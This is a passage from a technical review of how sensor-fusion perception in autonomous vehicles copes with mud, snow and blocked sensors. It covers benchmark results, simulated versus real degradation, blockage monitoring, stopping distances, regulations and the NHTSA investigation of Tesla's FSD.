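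A faulty sensor can do more harm than a missing one. The clearest case is Thai and colleagues' test of MoME under crosstalk, in which signals from another LiDAR create false points. MoME's mAP fell from 71.2% to 10.8%, well below the 42.4% it scores with no LiDAR points. Published results for BEVFusion under crosstalk are around 67%, so the drop is not typical of fusion networks, and a result this extreme should be replicated independently. A likely explanation is that the router had learned to rely less on LiDAR only when it returned no points.

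*MambaFusion* reports a milder example, in which the detector keeps 67% of its mAP without LiDAR but only 61% when the LiDAR loses part of its field of view. Similarly, MoME did better with no cameras than with wet lenses, as described earlier. In all three cases, the network would have performed better without the faulty sensor's data.

Most networks do better with muddy images than with black ones, so a fusion system should not always discard a degraded camera's data. It has to estimate how much to rely on the data, and some evidence suggests that a network can learn to do this. In the repair modules of Thai and colleagues, the correction to the finest image features was about 4% as large as the features on clean images, but 16% to 19% as large on noisy ones. The modules respond to noise without a separate signal that it is present, though mud may be harder for them to detect.

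### Faults seen in training

A network should do better on a fault it has trained on. This is useful if the same fault occurs on the road, but real dirt varies in shape, thickness and position in ways that no simulation fully covers. Results on familiar faults therefore overstate how well the network will handle new ones.

Ding and colleagues provide a direct measure of the difference, because they tested limited LiDAR views both with and without training on them:

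| Network | Training data | LiDAR limited to 180° | LiDAR limited to 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | Clean | 31.0 | 22.0 |
| BEVFusion | Limited views included | 46.4 | 41.5 |
| Decouple-and-recouple network | Clean | 36.9 | 29.6 |
| Decouple-and-recouple network | Limited views included | 49.6 | 45.2 |

Training on limited views raised BEVFusion's mAP by 15 to 20 points, while the new architecture alone raised it by 6 to 8. The BEVFusion rows may describe two different versions of the network, but these scored nearly the same when trained on clean data. Comparing a network trained on the tested fault with one trained on clean data would therefore mostly measure the difference in training. The paper's own comparison has this flaw in one row, which lists TransFusion as trained on limited views even though its scores, 29.3% and 20.3%, are identical to those of the clean-trained TransFusion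 in nuScenes-R.

The problem is easy to overlook when a model is exposed to the test corruptions in pretraining. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* presents RoboDistill, a detector built on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large image network, and describes the faults in KITTI-C and nuScenes-C as "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data. But in pretraining, SAM learned to reconstruct clean driving images from copies with three quarters of the image hidden and the rest altered by corruptions that included every type the benchmark defines.

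In simulated rain, this pretraining raised the score on KITTI-C from 56.8% to 86.8%, but the gain on nuScenes-C was only 2.6 points. Pretraining also exposed SAM to driving images, so exposure to the corruptions may account for only part of either gain. Pretraining on clean driving images alone would separate the two effects, as would omitting one family of corruptions from pretraining and testing on it. The more robust models were also slower, with speed falling from 10.8 frames per second for the baseline to 3.0 for the largest version.

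Thai and colleagues trained their repair modules on faults at strengths 1 to 3. On KITTI-C they tested all five strengths, so at least the two highest were outside the training range. On nuScenes they tested the common corruptions only at strength 2, which is within that range.

### Gaps in the tests

The next table summarises the faults that each design met in training and testing. "Before" means the closest comparable network without the new design.

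| Design | Faults in training | Partial faults in tests | Clean mAP before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned MVX-Net | Same types as in the test | Mud, limited LiDAR view | 61.0, 59.4 |
| MambaFusion | Whole sensor hidden | Limited LiDAR view, noise, weather | No comparison |
| MoME | Whole sensor hidden | Mud, limited LiDAR view, fewer beams | 70.3, 71.2 |
| SB-BEVFusion | Whole sensor hidden | Fewer beams, fog, blur | 66.9, 67.4 |
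| ModalPatch | None | None, only total loss | Unchanged by design |
| Feature repair on MoME | Camera and LiDAR corruptions | Mud, limited LiDAR view, fewer beams | 71.2, 70.7 |
| Decouple-and-recouple network | None | Limited LiDAR view, fewer beams, weather | 68.5, 69.5 |

Only three of the seven designs were tested with dirt on the lens, all using the mud masks from nuScenes-R. None of the seven includes radar. Essl and colleagues note that their module could accept radar features on the same grid, but they discarded the radar data. SMAB, described in the previous section, was trained with radar sometimes missing but tested only on complete dropouts.

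### Whether late fusion already meets the goal

With late fusion, an empty point cloud cannot affect the camera detector, so Yu and colleagues argue for this design when a mid-level network fails the single-sensor criterion. They acknowledge that engineers usually cannot train the detectors and the merging step together and have to maintain three components instead of one.

Late fusion can tolerate an absent sensor as long as the merging step accepts boxes from one detector alone. Corrupted data are harder to handle because the right merging rule depends on the fault, so late fusion also needs a way to determine which sensor is reliable. A rule that keeps every box from either detector preserves a car that the LiDAR detects but mud on the camera lens hides. The same rule also keeps a false car created by crosstalk in the LiDAR data. Requiring both detectors to agree would remove the false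 car, but it would also delete the real one.

Late fusion is still a useful baseline, but the studies above mostly compare mid-level networks with one another. A fair test would use the same image and LiDAR networks in a late-fusion system and a mid-level one, and apply the same mud, limited views and crosstalk to both. If the mid-level system did better only on clean data, that advantage would have to be weighed against its failures with faulty sensors.

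## Whether simulated occlusion predicts results with dirty sensors

Suppose a fusion network keeps 60% of its mAP when a script covers its cameras with simulated mud. Anyone who concludes that it would also keep about 60% on a car with muddy lenses makes five assumptions:

1. Simulated mud lowers the network's accuracy as much as real mud would.
2. Networks rank in the same order with simulated mud as with real mud.
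3. The other sensors stay clean while the cameras are dirty.
4. Scores for separate frames describe a drive on which the mud stays in place.
5. It is fair to count a miss when no sensor can detect the object.

No published study appears to have run the same fusion network on both simulated and real dirt. The closest evidence comes from fog, rain and snow, and much of it concerns cameras alone.

### The size of the loss

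The most direct comparison comes from PAVIN, a fog and rain chamber run by the French institute Cerema. As *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* describes, researchers filmed 100 pedestrians there in clear air and in artificial fog with a visibility of about 23 metres. They then added simulated fog of the same visibility to the clear images and ran one detector, YOLOv3, on both sets. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve at an IoU threshold of 0.7:

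| Pedestrians carrying | Clear air | Fog in the chamber | Simulated fog | Loss in the chamber | Simulated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing bulky | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Small items | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Large items | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| All | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The simulated scores are 8% to 13% lower than the chamber scores, but the simulated fog reduced the detector's accuracy 1.5 to 2 times as much as the chamber fog did. The simulated fog may be only slightly too severe, because the chamber fog also gave a score of 0.50 when visibility fell to 19 to 21 metres.

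Test halls have limits too. Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025) recorded camera and LiDAR data in an indoor hall with measured fog and rain for *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*. In rain of 100 millimetres per hour, the detector DETR found a pedestrian dummy 40 metres away, but YOLO11 did not. But this result depends on a single dummy. In the PAVIN fog, scores based on two pedestrians varied by about 30%, and it took 15 pedestrians to bring the variation below 10%. The hall also has no wind or dust, and Fadl and colleagues leave comparing the data with outdoor recordings to future work.

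### The ranking of networks

A simulation that exaggerates every network's drop in score could still identify the best network. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this with networks that label each pixel of an image, all trained on Cityscapes, a set of ordinary street images. The group ran them on Cityscapes images with 15 simulated corruptions and on ACDC, a set of real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the networks' scores on the simulated corruptions and on ACDC, which is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

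| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy overall but not for every condition. Judging by the squared correlations, the simulation accounts for 58% of the variation between networks for the average but only 12% for fog. Even the 58% may partly reflect general quality, since a network that is better in clear weather will tend to score higher on both tests. The frost corruption is the most similar to lens occlusion because it blends a picture of frost into the image, but ACDC has no images taken through frosted lenses to compare it with.

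An older study contains a change in ranking. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, trained the detector Faster R-CNN on ordinary images, on "stylized" copies repainted with the textures of paintings, and on both. They tested it on corrupted Cityscapes images and on real snow in the driving dataset BDD100K, with separate training for each dataset. These are the AP scores:

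| Training images | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, corrupted | BDD100K, clear | BDD100K, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 27.8 | 23.6 |
| Stylized | 28.5 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 18.7 |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 27.7 | 24.2 |

Stylized training scores higher than ordinary training under simulated corruption but almost 5 points lower in real snow, probably because the simulated corruption was more severe. The ordinary detector kept 33% of its clean-data score under simulated corruption and 85% in real snow, so accuracy on clean data mattered much more in the snow. Ranking the training methods by the share of their clean-data score they kept gives the same order in both tests, with stylized training first and ordinary training last. Researchers therefore need to match the severity of the two tests before checking whether a ranking carries over.

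Networks can rank differently even under two simulated corruptions. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in photographs, takes pairs of corruptions and correlates the relative losses they cause across networks. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for only one of 253 pairs. The median was 0.66 for pairs within a family of related corruptions and 0.51 for pairs from different families. A ranking under simulated mud may therefore fail to predict the ranking under simulated water, let alone under real mud.

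### Checks on realism

Kumar and colleagues call their occlusions approximations and the extreme settings stress tests. They checked realism by eye and judged that the dirt, water, haze and scratches in the camera images looked natural. For LiDAR, they confirmed by inspection that the scripts had removed the intended points, but this could not show whether a dirty sensor cover would remove the same ones.

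How realistic a simulation looks is an unreliable guide to how well it predicts real results. The simulated snow in the study by Agnihotri and colleagues looks unlike real snow, yet it had the highest correlation. The simulated fog in the PAVIN study looked realistic but caused too large a loss.

Other groups have used image statistics instead. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which presents the camera benchmark RoboBEV, reports similar trends in the pixel histograms of simulated and real bad-weather images. But it also found that motion blur barely changes the histogram but lowers detection scores considerably, so images with matching histograms can affect detection very differently. *CrowdCC* keeps its simulated rain and snow within the range of statistics measured on real photographs, and states that this does not test whether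 rankings carry over.

*Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) trains classifiers on point clouds from real snow and fog and applies them to simulated versions. A classifier may rely on one telltale feature, such as stray points near the sensor, that hardly matters to a detector.

A more demanding check is to train a network on simulated degradation and test it on real degradation. In the RoboBEV study, this raised the NDS of the camera detector FCOS3D from 8.5% to 12.5% on real night scenes, but only from 32.0% to 33.0% in real rain. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) reports a 14.9% improvement in object detection on real rainy nuScenes images after training on rendered rain. Such gains are weak evidence that the simulation is realistic, because training on images that don't resemble the real conditions can also help. Michaelis and colleagues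 improved their detector's performance in real snow and at night by adding images stylized as paintings to the training data.

Even masks from real dirt can be inaccurate. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) found imprecise annotations in WoodScape, the source of the soiling masks in Occluded nuScenes, so some of those masks may not follow the edges of the dirt.

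Researchers could make a more direct check with existing data. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) divides nuScenes images into 24,134 clear and 6,028 rainy ones. Running the same networks on the rainy images and on clear images with simulated water would show whether the networks rank in the same order on both. The exact drops in performance would be harder to compare, because weather stations report only hourly averages and a rainy image may have been taken through a dry lens.

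### Recordings with snow and ice on the sensors

The best recordings of covered sensors for fusion research come from South Korea. Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022), in *K-Radar*, collected 35,000 frames of camera, LiDAR and 4D radar data in seven kinds of weather. After five minutes of driving in heavy snow, snow covered the front camera and the front surfaces of the LiDAR and radar. Sleet froze into a layer of frost on the LiDAR, whereas ordinary raindrops slid off. The group trained similar networks on LiDAR and radar data and measured their 3D AP for cars:

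| Weather | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 52.3 | 49.9 |
| Rain | 44.5 | 42.0 |
| Sleet | 22.7 | 41.5 |
| Heavy snow | 29.7 | 44.5 |

LiDAR does slightly better in normal weather and rain, but radar does far better when ice or snow builds up. This agrees with the laboratory finding that dry snow hardly weakens a radar signal. Comparisons between weather types are less certain because the roads and traffic differ and only seven of the 58 sequences show heavy snow.

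As the car drives forwards, snow collects on the front of the LiDAR and hides objects ahead. Sector removal imitates this better than random dropout does. BEVFusion performs far better under random loss than under directional loss, so testing it with random dropout alone could greatly overestimate how well it would perform with a snow-covered LiDAR.

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used K-Radar to test fusion with occluded cameras. They sorted the sequences into 21 with clear images, 28 with partly occluded images, and 9 in which snow, rain or fog hid every object from the camera. They then added a camera branch to two networks that fuse LiDAR and radar, L4DR and 3D-LRF. These are the AP scores for cars in the bird's-eye view:

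| Network | Clear images | Partly occluded | Fully occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, no camera | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with camera | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR with camera and RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, no camera | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF with camera and RAF | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

An ordinary camera branch improves results when the images are clear but worsens them when the images are occluded. It lowers 3D-LRF's score by 13.4 points in the fully occluded sequences. Both networks fail the single-sensor criterion in those sequences because they would do better without the camera. Dong and colleagues found the same kind of failure in simulation, where four of six networks did worse with wet lenses than with no cameras. The real recordings thus support the simulated result that an occluded camera can be worse than none, but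 they don't confirm the exact size of the effect.

RAF reduces the harm by estimating a reliability R between 0 and 1 for each position in the image. It multiplies the camera features there by 0.2 + 0.8 × R, so completely unreliable features keep a fifth of their strength. With RAF, the camera adds 1.5 to 3.7 points in partly occluded sequences and subtracts at most 0.4 in fully occluded ones. The training data included images with the same kinds of occlusion, so RAF might do less well with kinds of dirt missing from that data.

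### Sensors that fail together

Most simulated tests degrade one sensor and leave the others clean. But in the K-Radar sequences with fully occluded images, the two versions without a camera also scored much lower than in the clear sequences. L4DR fell by 18 points and 3D-LRF by 30. The LiDAR and radar data were evidently less useful when the network had to rely on them in place of the camera, although different roads may explain part of the drop. In the partly occluded sequences, the same two versions did slightly better than in the clear ones, so a partly covered lens does not always coincide with poor data from the other sensors.

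Shared causes also make combined failures much more frequent. Suppose the cameras and the LiDAR are each blocked for 1% of driving time. If the failures were independent, both would be blocked at once for 0.01% of the time. If the same snow covers both, so that the LiDAR is blocked for half of the time that the cameras are, both are blocked at once for 0.5% of the time, which is fifty times as long. Tests that drop each sensor independently, like those of ModalPatch, include combined failures but make them too rare relative to single ones.

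A more realistic simulation would start from an event, such as a splash from a lorry on the left, and cover the left cameras, the left radars and the left part of the LiDAR at the same time. The severity would still have to differ between sensors, since in K-Radar, snow disabled the front camera and LiDAR but left the radar usable.

### From single frames to a whole drive

Average precision treats every frame as a separate test. If ten pedestrians each appear in 40 frames, a detector that misses each of them in four scattered frames has the same 90% recall as one that misses a single pedestrian in all 40. Tracking software can fill the first detector's gaps, but it can't track a pedestrian who is never detected. Mud that stays in place makes the second pattern of misses more likely.

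Networks that reuse information from earlier frames also carry errors forward. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* compares the features that one such network, BEVFormer, computes from clean and corrupted images. The error in the features grew over successive corrupted frames, though it remained smaller than when the network didn't use earlier frames. A test that degrades only the current frame would miss this growth and overestimate the network's accuracy on a long drive.

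Severity also changes during a drive. The snow on the K-Radar car built up over minutes, whereas a simulation usually keeps severity fixed. Predicting the result of a drive would require continuous recordings, scored both as occlusion increases and as performance recovers after cleaning.

### Objects that no sensor can detect

Simulated tests have one clear advantage over real recordings, because annotators labelled the objects before the script hid them, whereas real snow can hide an object from the annotators too. Paek and colleagues normally drew boxes around LiDAR points. Where those points were missing, they used the radar image and a dashboard camera, and set the vehicle's height to a standard value for its type. An object that none of these sensors recorded would have no label.

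A detector can score better on real data than in simulation because annotators may miss objects in real recordings that remain labeled in simulated tests. Suppose ten cars are on the road and snow leaves only six detectable. A network that finds all six has a recall of 60% in a simulated test, where all ten cars are labeled. In a real recording, annotators might label those six and one more that they can see in the dashboard camera footage, which gives a recall of 86%. Differences between simulated and real scores can therefore come from the labels rather than the dirt.

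The four hidden cars matter for safety but are little help in comparing fusion methods, unless a network with a memory detected them earlier. Researchers could therefore report two counts of misses, one covering every labelled object and the other covering only objects that still have at least one radar or LiDAR point or a visible patch in an image. The second count would also measure how often a network misses an object that a working sensor has recorded.

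### Conclusions that do not need realism

Defenders of stress tests can reply that a test can expose a fault without resembling real road conditions. The seven unprepared fusion networks tested by Zhang and colleagues scored almost zero without LiDAR points, even though their cameras were working normally. An empty point cloud is the same whether a script, a broken cable or packed snow causes it. The result shows that these networks could not detect objects with their cameras alone, however rare a complete loss of LiDAR points may be.

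Other conclusions require much more from the simulation:

| Conclusion | What the simulation has to get right |
|---|---|
| The network cannot work without LiDAR | The empty point cloud |
| A blocked direction does more harm than scattered losses | The broad pattern of missing data |
| One network tolerates mud better than another | Severity and appearance, closely enough to preserve the order |
| A car with a muddy lens misses a certain share of pedestrians | Severity, appearance, persistence, the state of the other sensors, and the labels |
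| Mud causes a certain number of misses per 1,000 kilometres | All of these, and how often and how long mud covers the lens |

Under partial occlusion, researchers can check whether unnatural edges cause a failure by keeping the patch's shape and changing its edges, colour and texture. If the network misses the same objects each time, the hidden area is probably the cause.

A failure in a stress test is also more informative than a success. BEVFusion fails the single-sensor criterion when the LiDAR has a narrow view, although its results with heavy random dropout might suggest that it can fall back on its cameras.

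## Detecting a blocked sensor and driving safely with it

A vehicle with a muddy sensor can stay safe if its other sensors still detect what is in its path, or if it detects the mud early enough to slow down or stop. Detection scores such as mAP show little about either. They summarise a whole test set, so they do not show which object a detector missed, how near it was, how long the miss lasted or whether the vehicle had any sign that a sensor was failing.

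### Stopping distance

The distance a vehicle needs to stop depends on its speed v, the delay t before the brakes act and the deceleration a:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) covers 12.5 metres before it starts to brake and 52 metres while braking, or about 65 metres in total. At 8 m/s (29 km/h), it stops in about 9 metres.

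Suppose dirt reduces the distance at which the car first detects a stationary vehicle ahead. The table shows what happens if the car brakes as soon as it detects the vehicle and does not steer around it:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Detected at 100 m | Detected at 50 m | Detected at 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 9 m | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 15 m/s | 26 m | Stops | Stops | Hits at 4 m/s |
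| 25 m/s | 65 m | Stops | Hits at 13 m/s | Hits at 22 m/s |

Losing every detection between 50 and 100 metres makes no difference at 8 m/s, but at 25 m/s it causes a crash at about 48 km/h. Rain and slush make this worse because they also lengthen the braking distance. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs about 91 metres to stop from 25 m/s.

Recall does not distinguish between missing distant objects and missing nearby ones. In a test set with 100 objects, ten of them more than 50 metres away, a detector that misses only those ten has a recall of 90%, and so does one that misses ten nearer objects instead. The first would be adequate on a slow residential street, but the second could hit someone at almost any speed. A more useful measure would count only objects in the vehicle's path and record a miss if the detector found them too late for the vehicle to stop from a stated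 speed.

### How a system can recognise a blocked sensor

For cameras, a soiling classifier labels each part of the image as clean or soiled. Valeo collected its labelled images of dirty lenses for this purpose. The software can also compare successive frames, since an area that stays blurred and unchanged for several seconds while the car moves is probably dirty. This evidence is weak when the car is standing still, at night, or where the image shows only sky.

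A LiDAR can detect some dirt on its cover because the dirt reflects the pulse almost immediately. Dark mud can absorb the pulse instead, so the software also needs to check for missing data. The road around the car normally returns points in most directions, so a sector with no points suggests a blocked cover.

This second check works less well for radar, because even a clean radar may receive almost no echoes from an empty road. The radar can instead measure the signal that a wet cover reflects back into the antenna. The software can also track the strength of echoes from signs, barriers and other cars over several minutes. If all the echoes weaken, a layer on the cover is a likely cause, but this method is too slow to detect a sudden splash.

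Comparing sensors can reveal faults that are hard to find in one sensor's data. If the LiDAR and the front camera both detect a car 40 metres ahead and the radar repeatedly does not, the radar is suspect. With only two sensors, a disagreement does not show which one is at fault. Clean sensors can also disagree, for example because a pedestrian reflects radar weakly. If snow covers all the sensors, they may not disagree at all. The comparison has to use each sensor's own detections, because a fusion network that compensates for a dirty lens can hide the fault in its combined output.

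Every monitor has to balance late warnings against false ones. A monitor that checks a camera once a second and wrongly reports dirt in 1% of checks would raise 36 false alarms an hour. If it warned only after three alarms in a row, and the errors were independent, it would give about one false warning every 280 hours. But a car at 25 m/s would travel another 50 metres before a correct warning. Real errors are also rarely independent, since a long shadow or a plain wall can cause false alarms for several seconds.

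### Networks that estimate the severity

A monitor that reports only "clean" or "dirty" gives the vehicle little basis for choosing a response. In their May 2025 work, Morales and Habibi trained small networks to classify the noise in camera and radar data into 11 levels, from 0% to 100%. The camera network classified 6,272 of 10,086 test images correctly (62.2%). The radar network classified 446 of 2,145 point clouds correctly (20.8%), compared with about 9% for guessing.

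The paper reports an overall accuracy of 54.4%, but its counts give 54.9%. Both figures mainly reflect the camera results, because the test contained almost five times as many images as radar point clouds. The unweighted average of the camera and radar accuracies is 41.5%. The training data were also limited to two short camera scenes, neither with night driving, and three short radar scenes.

However, accuracy on exact levels is a strict measure. Neighbouring radar levels differ by only 1 decibel, and a network that predicts 40% when the true level is 50% may still trigger the right response. A more informative measure for safety would be how often a network classifies a badly degraded sensor as usable.

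A network can also estimate reliability separately for each part of the view. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, built a camera-LiDAR driving network called VG-SAF that does this. During training, the software that adds a fault also produces a mask M, which runs from 0 for an intact pixel to 1 for a destroyed one. The network learns to raise its estimated variance V, a measure of its own uncertainty, to match:

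V_target = V_clean × e^(αM)

For most outputs, α is 3, so the target for a destroyed pixel is about 20 times the clean value. The fusion step then gives less weight to features with high variance.

The rise in variance depended strongly on the fault. Simulated mud or debris at an average severity of 59% raised the camera's variance to 11.8 times its clean level. A blocked LiDAR sector at an average severity of 64% raised the LiDAR's variance to 37.7 times its clean level. A shift in camera colours raised the camera's variance to only 1.1 times, though this fault was also mild. The network had been trained on all these types of fault, so the figures do not show how it would respond to unfamiliar dirt. VG-SAF also produces one uncertainty value for the whole planned path, and Tao and colleagues suggest passing this value to a safety controller.

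### Cleaning, slowing down, handing over and stopping

Wipers or jets of water and air can remove the blockage, but the vehicle has to check the sensor again because dried mud may remain or a wiper may spread it into a film. Washing also briefly covers the lens with water, so cleaning cameras with overlapping views one after another avoids blurring all of them at once.

If cleaning fails, the vehicle can drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it still detects objects. Solving the stopping formula for speed gives:

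v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − a × t

D is the reliable detection distance. In the earlier radar example, a wet layer reduced the detection range for a pedestrian from 80 to 40 metres. With the same delay and braking as before, and using radar alone, the maximum speed falls from 28 to 19 m/s, or from about 101 to 69 km/h. The vehicle can apply this rule only if it estimates D, which requires knowing how severe the blockage is. Driving much slower than other traffic also creates a risk.

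If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take over, a car at 25 m/s travels 125 metres before the handover is complete. Fusion that tolerates a blocked sensor can keep the car on a safe path during that time, provided the system warns the driver as soon as the problem starts.

A vehicle without an attentive driver must be able to stop by itself. Stopping in the lane is simplest but exposes the car to traffic from behind. Pulling over is safer on many roads, but it relies on the side and rear sensors, which may be covered by the same spray that blocked the first sensor.

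The system can sometimes react without first identifying the faulty sensor. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that learns from a planner's outputs which plans are likely to end in a collision. A separate component decides how to react, and in the simulated tests it brakes. Such a monitor could respond to faults that nobody listed in advance. It might also miss some of the most dangerous ones, since a planner that receives no sign of a pedestrian can produce an ordinary plan.

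### Rules and standards

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving task within a lane. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. The regulation's introduction, which the industry website MarkLines reproduces, requires an active system to manage all situations, including failures, without endangering the occupants or other road users. The system must also be able to hand control back to the driver safely, and to stop if the driver does not respond appropriately.

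The regulation's annex on tests has three parts, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The first lists physical tests that every system must undergo for approval. The second requires confirmation that the system meets other provisions, with at least one physical test for each where possible. The third contains further scenarios whose relevance depends on the conditions in which the system is meant to operate.

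In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations that *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs), and GTR No. 26 is a parallel technical regulation. A proposal that month to amend the draft rules, summarised in *ADS* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), concerns the description of how an automated feature responds to failures, with options including fallback operation, redundancy, a diversity of systems and the removal of automated functions. A draft GlobalAutoRegs guidance entry covers performance in normal, critical and failure situations. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in October 2026 experts held a first workshop on applying the rules.

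A camera covered in mud may still work as its designers intended, with no broken part and no error code. The international standard ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, which arises from a system's limits rather than from a fault. A manufacturer that analysed only broken cables and failed chips would therefore overlook most sensor occlusion.

These rules and standards do not seem to prescribe a common blockage test with a stated material, thickness and covered area. Manufacturers can choose designs suited to their own sensors, but two approved vehicles may have passed very different tests. The measured water films and mud layers described earlier would be a reasonable starting point for such a test.

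The UN rules place more responsibility on the driver when a system only assists with driving. The regulation on driver control assistance systems, published by EUR-Lex, states that such a system might not recognise certain environmental conditions and that the driver is expected to be in control at all times. This works only if the driver notices the problem or is warned in time, which is the issue in a US investigation of Tesla.

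### The US investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that requires supervision despite its name. On 17 October 2024, the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after four reports of crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and expanded it from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3,203,754 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). An engineering analysis typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

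FSD uses only cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect degraded camera performance. This software allegedly fails to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, and Just Auto reports that the agency is examining six more.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that limitations in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

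The latest official step appears to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with a reply due by 12 August. As of early December 2026, the investigation appears to be still open. The letter asks Tesla for several time intervals:

- from the first appearance of the obscuring condition to its recognition
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
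- from first detection to a warning
- from the warning to disengagement

Together these intervals determine whether a driver can still act. At 25 m/s, a warning one second before impact leaves the driver 25 metres to stop, but stopping takes 65 metres even with a half-second reaction.

NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and what Tesla has done to reduce false braking in poor visibility. These questions concern the balance between late and false warnings. The agency also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone.

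The case does not show how fusion would have performed, and it is mainly about visibility, not sensor occlusion. NHTSA defines the relevant conditions as ones the vehicle cannot clear, such as glare, fog and airborne dust. This would exclude water that a wiper removes. However, the letter also asks about an update to how FSD handles camera cleaning and occlusions. Nine crashes do not establish a crash rate, but NHTSA has requested monthly mileage for each driving mode, which would help it estimate one.

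### Whether perception loss predicts driving loss

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's decisions change what its sensors record next, so a small steering error can grow or correct itself. Most studies of planning use recordings, in which the car follows its original path whatever the planner decides. In one such test on nuScenes, *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) measured the average distance between planned and recorded positions, together with the rate at which planned paths collided with other road users:

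| Camera images | Position error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 0.59 m | 0.09% |
| Only the front view | 0.68 m | 0.22% |
| All blank | 2.76 m | 1.83% |

With only the front view, the position error rose by 15% but the collision rate more than doubled. Even a measure based on the planned path can therefore poorly predict the change in collisions.

Relative collision scores have the same weakness as retention. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports a relative collision score of 908% under extreme weather, while OpenEMMA, a planner based on a language model, stayed below 100%. The paper attributes OpenEMMA's low score to a collision rate that was already high without corruption, so the score does not mean that OpenEMMA is safer.

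Tao and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They chose a camera fault and a LiDAR fault for each route and applied the relevant ones to every frame. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic violation. TransFuser, the main comparison, combines sensor data through attention without estimating each sensor's reliability.

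| Network | Sensor corrupted | Route completed | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | Camera | 84.6% | 0.40 | 32.1 |
| VG-SAF | Camera | 91.2% | 0.51 | 42.6 |
| TransFuser | LiDAR | 88.7% | 0.44 | 36.4 |
| VG-SAF | LiDAR | 92.5% | 0.53 | 44.9 |
| TransFuser | Both | 77.4% | 0.34 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | Both | 86.8% | 0.47 | 38.2 |

Route completion alone would overstate how well the cars drove, because cars that covered most of the route still committed many infractions. VG-SAF did better in all three conditions, which suggests that estimating reliability can improve driving as well as perception. But the standard deviations were 5 to 7 points over three runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The comparison includes no runs with both sensors clean and no detection scores, so it cannot show whether a loss of perception predicts a loss of driving performance.

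*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* tests that link directly. The researchers introduced faults into the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars. One driving system steered from camera images alone, and the other used LiDAR to find obstacles and plan a path. The researchers compared the results with the effects of the same faults on recorded data, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the faults in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

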